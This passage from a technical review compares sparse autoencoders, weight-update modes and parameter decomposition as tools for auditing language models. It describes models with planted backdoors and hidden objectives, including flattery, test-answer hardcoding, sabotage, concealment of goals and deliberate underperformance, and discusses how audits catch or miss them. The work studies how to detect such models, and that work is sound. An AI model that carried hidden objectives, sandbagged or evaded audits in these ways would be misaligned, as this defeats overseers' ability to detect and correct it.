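A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions from recorded activity. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes it as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the model's activity at one token, and f lists the strengths of the features. The function σ can be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Because f is much longer than x, the dictionary has many more directions than the activity has dimensions.

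Training minimises a loss with two terms, which *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) gives as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total strength of the features multiplied by a constant λ, which sets how much this term counts. In the example with three features, the directions add up to zero, so strengths of (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both reconstruct (2, 0) perfectly. The second term is 2λ for the first set of strengths and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is sparser. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest strengths at each token.

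The features come without names. An analyst usually infers what a feature means from the texts in which it is active.

### How a mode can mix two features

Suppose training adds two equally strong features to a weight matrix. The first turns the input direction b₁ into the output direction a₁, and the second turns b₂ into a₂. All four vectors have length one. The inputs are at right angles, but the outputs are only 60 degrees apart. With b₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (0, 1), a₁ = (0.87, 0.5) and a₂ = (0.87, −0.5), the weight change is

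```
ΔW = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ = | 0.87   0.87 |
                     | 0.50  -0.50 |
```

The two rows are at right angles, so the left singular vectors are the axes, and the singular values are the lengths of the rows, 1.22 and 0.71. Neither axis is a feature. The first, (1, 0), lies halfway between a₁ and a₂ and has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with both. The second has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a₁ and −0.5 with a₂.

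If a₁ stood for whales and a₂ for flattery, the top mode would probably decode into words for both, and the second would look like a contrast between them. An analyst could easily conclude that training had produced one strong, blended behaviour and one weak one.

Modes mix features much less when one feature dominates. If the first feature were three times as strong as the second, the top mode would lie 3 degrees from a₁, and the second mode would have a similarity of 0.84 with a₂. This may help explain why modes revealed the planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B so clearly, since one behaviour accounted for a large share of the fine-tuning data.

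An SAE can separate the two equal features if they occur separately in the text. When only the first input is present, ΔW adds a₁ to the activity. Describing a₁ takes either one feature of strength 1 or both singular vectors, with strengths of 0.87 and 0.5 that total 1.37. The loss is lower when the total strength is smaller, so it is lower with a₁ as a dictionary entry. But if the two inputs always occur together, ΔW always adds a₁ + a₂, which is the top singular vector with strength 1.73. Describing that sum with a₁ and a₂ as separate features takes a total strength of 2, so an SAE trained on such text would learn the same blend as singular value decomposition.

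### The two bases side by side

| | Modes of ΔW | Sparse dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | at most the smaller side of the matrix | the analyst's choice, often far more than the activity has dimensions |
| What the analyst needs | weights from before and after training | a large sample of the model's activity |
| Uniqueness | fixed, apart from signs, if all singular values differ | can change from one SAE to the next |
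| Causal test | remove or add a mode in the weights | remove, add or replace a feature in the activity |
| Weak components | all present, but easily mixed | separate entries if common enough, otherwise missing |
| Change over time | decompose the weight change at each stage | requires a dictionary that several stages share |

The SAE's need for data matters most with backdoors. If the trigger never occurs in the SAE's training text, nothing in training would lead to a dictionary feature for it. The backdoor still changes the weights, so singular value decomposition includes it among the modes, although perhaps in those with small singular values.

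Changes during training are also easier to follow in the weights, as Pellegrino and colleagues did, because an SAE trained on one checkpoint may not fit the next. Crosscoders partly solve this problem by learning one shared list of feature strengths from the activity of two models, with a separate output direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction is long in the fine-tuned model and close to zero in the base model, fine-tuning may have added that feature.

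### Whether two runs find the same features

An SAE starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same activity can give two different dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces much of this variation to massive activations, the huge entries that Su and colleagues also found in hybrid models. In some models, these activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first activity component. This component has no unique sparse description, so each SAE builds it from a different set of features.

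The most important features, which an analyst would examine first, were the least reproducible. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This problem was not visible in the usual quality score, the share of variance explained. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component, which suggests that this remaining variance was only about 0.1% of the total.

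Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that two runs had in common rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. So a good part of the instability came from a fixable flaw rather than from using a dictionary. SAEs for hybrid models may need the same correction.

Singular value decomposition gives the same modes every time for a given ΔW, but this advantage is limited. When Altaf fine-tuned a model twice on the same kind of data, the strongest directions of the two updates overlapped only partly. A mode can therefore describe one ΔW exactly and still depend largely on chance in that training run.

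### Dictionary features in audits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams of people tried to find the hidden objective of the reward-exploiting model that Kocher and colleagues later studied. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams found it. Four teams are too few to compare auditing tools, and people who know the answer cannot play again. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, AI agents did the auditing and found a test model's hidden goal.

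*AuditBench* extends this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that describe it. Each model then went through one of two further kinds of training that taught it not to confess.

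An AI agent questioned each model through a chat interface, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

With the chat interface alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had a second language model write many openings of plain text, which the audited model then continued. The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model. It ran the audited model on 50 general prompts, listed the 50 strongest features at each token, and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme.

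SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user asked about specific legislation. For one of these, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it. A gain this large would occur by chance roughly once in 130 comparisons, so one such case among 56 models isn't remarkable in itself. It is more convincing because the SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Three other tools still did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes out of 16.

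Another case shows that useful features may not be enough. The behaviour was writing programs that pass a test by containing its expected answers. The SAE found closely related features, about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and *AuditBench* suggests that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

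The SAE tool also recorded activity only on general prompts, so it could miss behaviour that appears only in response to a specific trigger, as with a backdoor. One model praised everything written by Anthropic researchers but treated other people normally. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour. The agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when a tool made the model write users' messages, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

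### Negative results and the replies

Researchers outside auditing have also asked whether SAEs are better than simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used SAE features as inputs to probes, the simple classifiers that Bush and colleagues used to find plans in Sokoban agents. They tested four difficult conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAEs did better on some datasets, but combinations of methods that included SAEs did not consistently outperform combinations without them.

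In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and the test set contained kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe, which can use every direction of the activity, was nearly perfect on this test set. A probe restricted to one SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the test set.

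One possible reason was that the SAE had been trained on too little chat data, but further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the new prompts when it used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the SAE had probably lost relevant information. The team made SAE research a lower priority and doubted that crosscoders and similar methods would soon change its assessment.

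The best reply is that these tests do not match an auditor's task. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, which an auditor searching for an unknown objective does not have. An SAE produces its list of features without such examples. Smith and colleagues largely accept this and still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour, citing the work by Marks and colleagues as an example. They used their own SAE to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets, and corrected this before the comparison. The linear probes therefore benefited from a correction that the SAE had helped to prompt. However, both teams think that simpler methods could also have found such problems.

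### A dictionary for the recurrent state

Most SAEs describe the activation vector at each token, but the recurrent state of a Gated DeltaNet layer is a matrix, and each token adds a rank-one term to it. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained SAEs whose features are rank-one matrices vwᵀ. The vector w determines which queries retrieve the feature, and v is what they retrieve. For a 128 × 128 state, each feature takes 256 numbers, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted matrix. These features have the same form as modes, but they need not be at right angles to each other, and the SAE learns them from text.

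The main experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B. At tokens where features were active, Young replaced the model's own write with the most strongly active feature and measured how far the model's prediction moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the prediction stays the same. One comparison removed the write without replacing it, and the other replaced it with a random rank-one matrix. The table gives median divergences.

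| Layer | Feature inserted | Write removed | Random matrix inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

The feature did better than simple removal at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions, though this is a fairly easy test to pass. Judging by the medians, one feature undid about 63% of the damage in layer 9, but only 27% to 29% in the other two layers.

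A formula for later effects may be more useful to auditors. If a small amount of a feature enters the state, the logit of a given word changes at a later token by approximately

G × (w · q) × (v · o)

where q is the later token's query, o is the stored vector for the word, and G is the product of all the decay factors α since the write. The formula has no fitted parameters. For eight features, it explained a median of 98% of the variance in the measured effects. It connects what the model writes to its memory with how long the memory lasts, which the modes of the output matrix in Petrowitsch and colleagues' audits leave out.

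The main problem is scale. The replacement test succeeded in a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, where substituting the feature worked better than removal at 88.1% of positions. But its results were at chance level in Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid the same size as the one in which Petrowitsch and colleagues planted their backdoors. Young attributes this to the way the SAE was trained. Another problem is that fewer than 1% of individual features matched between runs, although the numbers of features in the two main classes varied by only 4% to 12%.

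Game-playing agents have received less attention. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained SAEs on an agent that had learned a simple task by reinforcement learning. Some features were easy to interpret, but many never activated.

### Splitting the weights into sparse parts

Parameter decomposition applies sparsity to weights instead of activity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original, chosen so that as few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's behaviour. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one parts. Unlike singular value decomposition, it can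 use more parts than the rank of the matrix. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this work to small transformers.

The example with two features at 60 degrees shows why this differs from singular value decomposition. The input b₁ has an overlap of 0.71 with each right singular vector, so producing a₁ requires both modes. If the parts are instead a₁b₁ᵀ and a₂b₂ᵀ, only the first contributes to the output for b₁. A method designed to use few parts on each input will therefore favor the original features, provided that the two inputs also occur separately.

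*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. For each input, the method identifies the parts that matter, and any combination of the others should be removable. During training, it searches for the partial removals that most disrupt the model's output and adjusts the parts until those removals barely change it. This is much stricter than a truncation test, which removes modes only in order of strength.

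They also compared the rank-one parts with transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. The rank-one parts gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts, and were about as easy to interpret. They also showed less feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept into several narrower entries. In attention layers, many parts spanned several heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only fragments of them. They could also use their understanding of the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

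This approach is attractive for audits because it describes the weights themselves without requiring the parts to be at right angles. But like an SAE, it needs data, and the model it was tested on was about a thousand times smaller than those in *AuditBench*. It also decomposes a network's complete weights, whereas an auditor would probably want to apply it to ΔW, where the parts that training added would not have to be separated from everything the model had already learned.

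### What Anthropic uses in its own audits

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, lists three methods for examining the model's internals as part of its alignment assessment: SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs. The list does not include modes of the weights. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activity. Attribution graphs trace how internal features influence one another and the output.

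*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradients to find the features that affected behaviour. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". These labels alone do not show what the model intends, because a feature called "strategic manipulation" might also be active when the model is only reading about manipulation.

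Audits still seem to rely mainly on behavioural tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts its analysis of the model's internals in a chapter on the reliability of the alignment assessment, after an automated audit of behaviour. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

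The automated summaries alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, but was lost when the agent averaged over thousands of them. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide. Treutlein and colleagues note that models trained to conceal their aims would be harder to catch, and internal evidence would matter most for those models. *AuditBench* mentions another auditing game from 2025 in which inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

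### The best case for each

Modes are strongest when an auditor has a clean base model and suspects a backdoor, because the auditor can find them without a triggered prompt. No SAE result described here matches what modes revealed about the whale backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B.

Dictionary features are most useful when subtraction cannot help, such as when the base model already had the objective. An SAE trained on the final model could include a feature for that objective if the SAE's training text makes the model act on it. SAEs also suit cases where training taught a model many equally strong things, because modes mix features most in those cases. The regulation case in *AuditBench* shows that features can lead an auditor to ask a question they would not otherwise have asked.

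No published audit appears to have used both modes of ΔW and dictionary features on the same model. Xu used both on small transformers, but to study arithmetic. Bushnaq and colleagues compared rank-one parts of the weights with dictionaries, but those parts were not singular modes and the model had no hidden objective.

*AuditBench* would suit a direct comparison. Its models, training data and agent are public, as is the original Llama model, so researchers could compute the modes and give them to the agent as another tool. The comparison would favour modes somewhat, because each hidden behaviour was trained in through a rank-64 LoRA update. A fair test would also need models in which training changed all the weights and the behaviour was a small part of what they learned.
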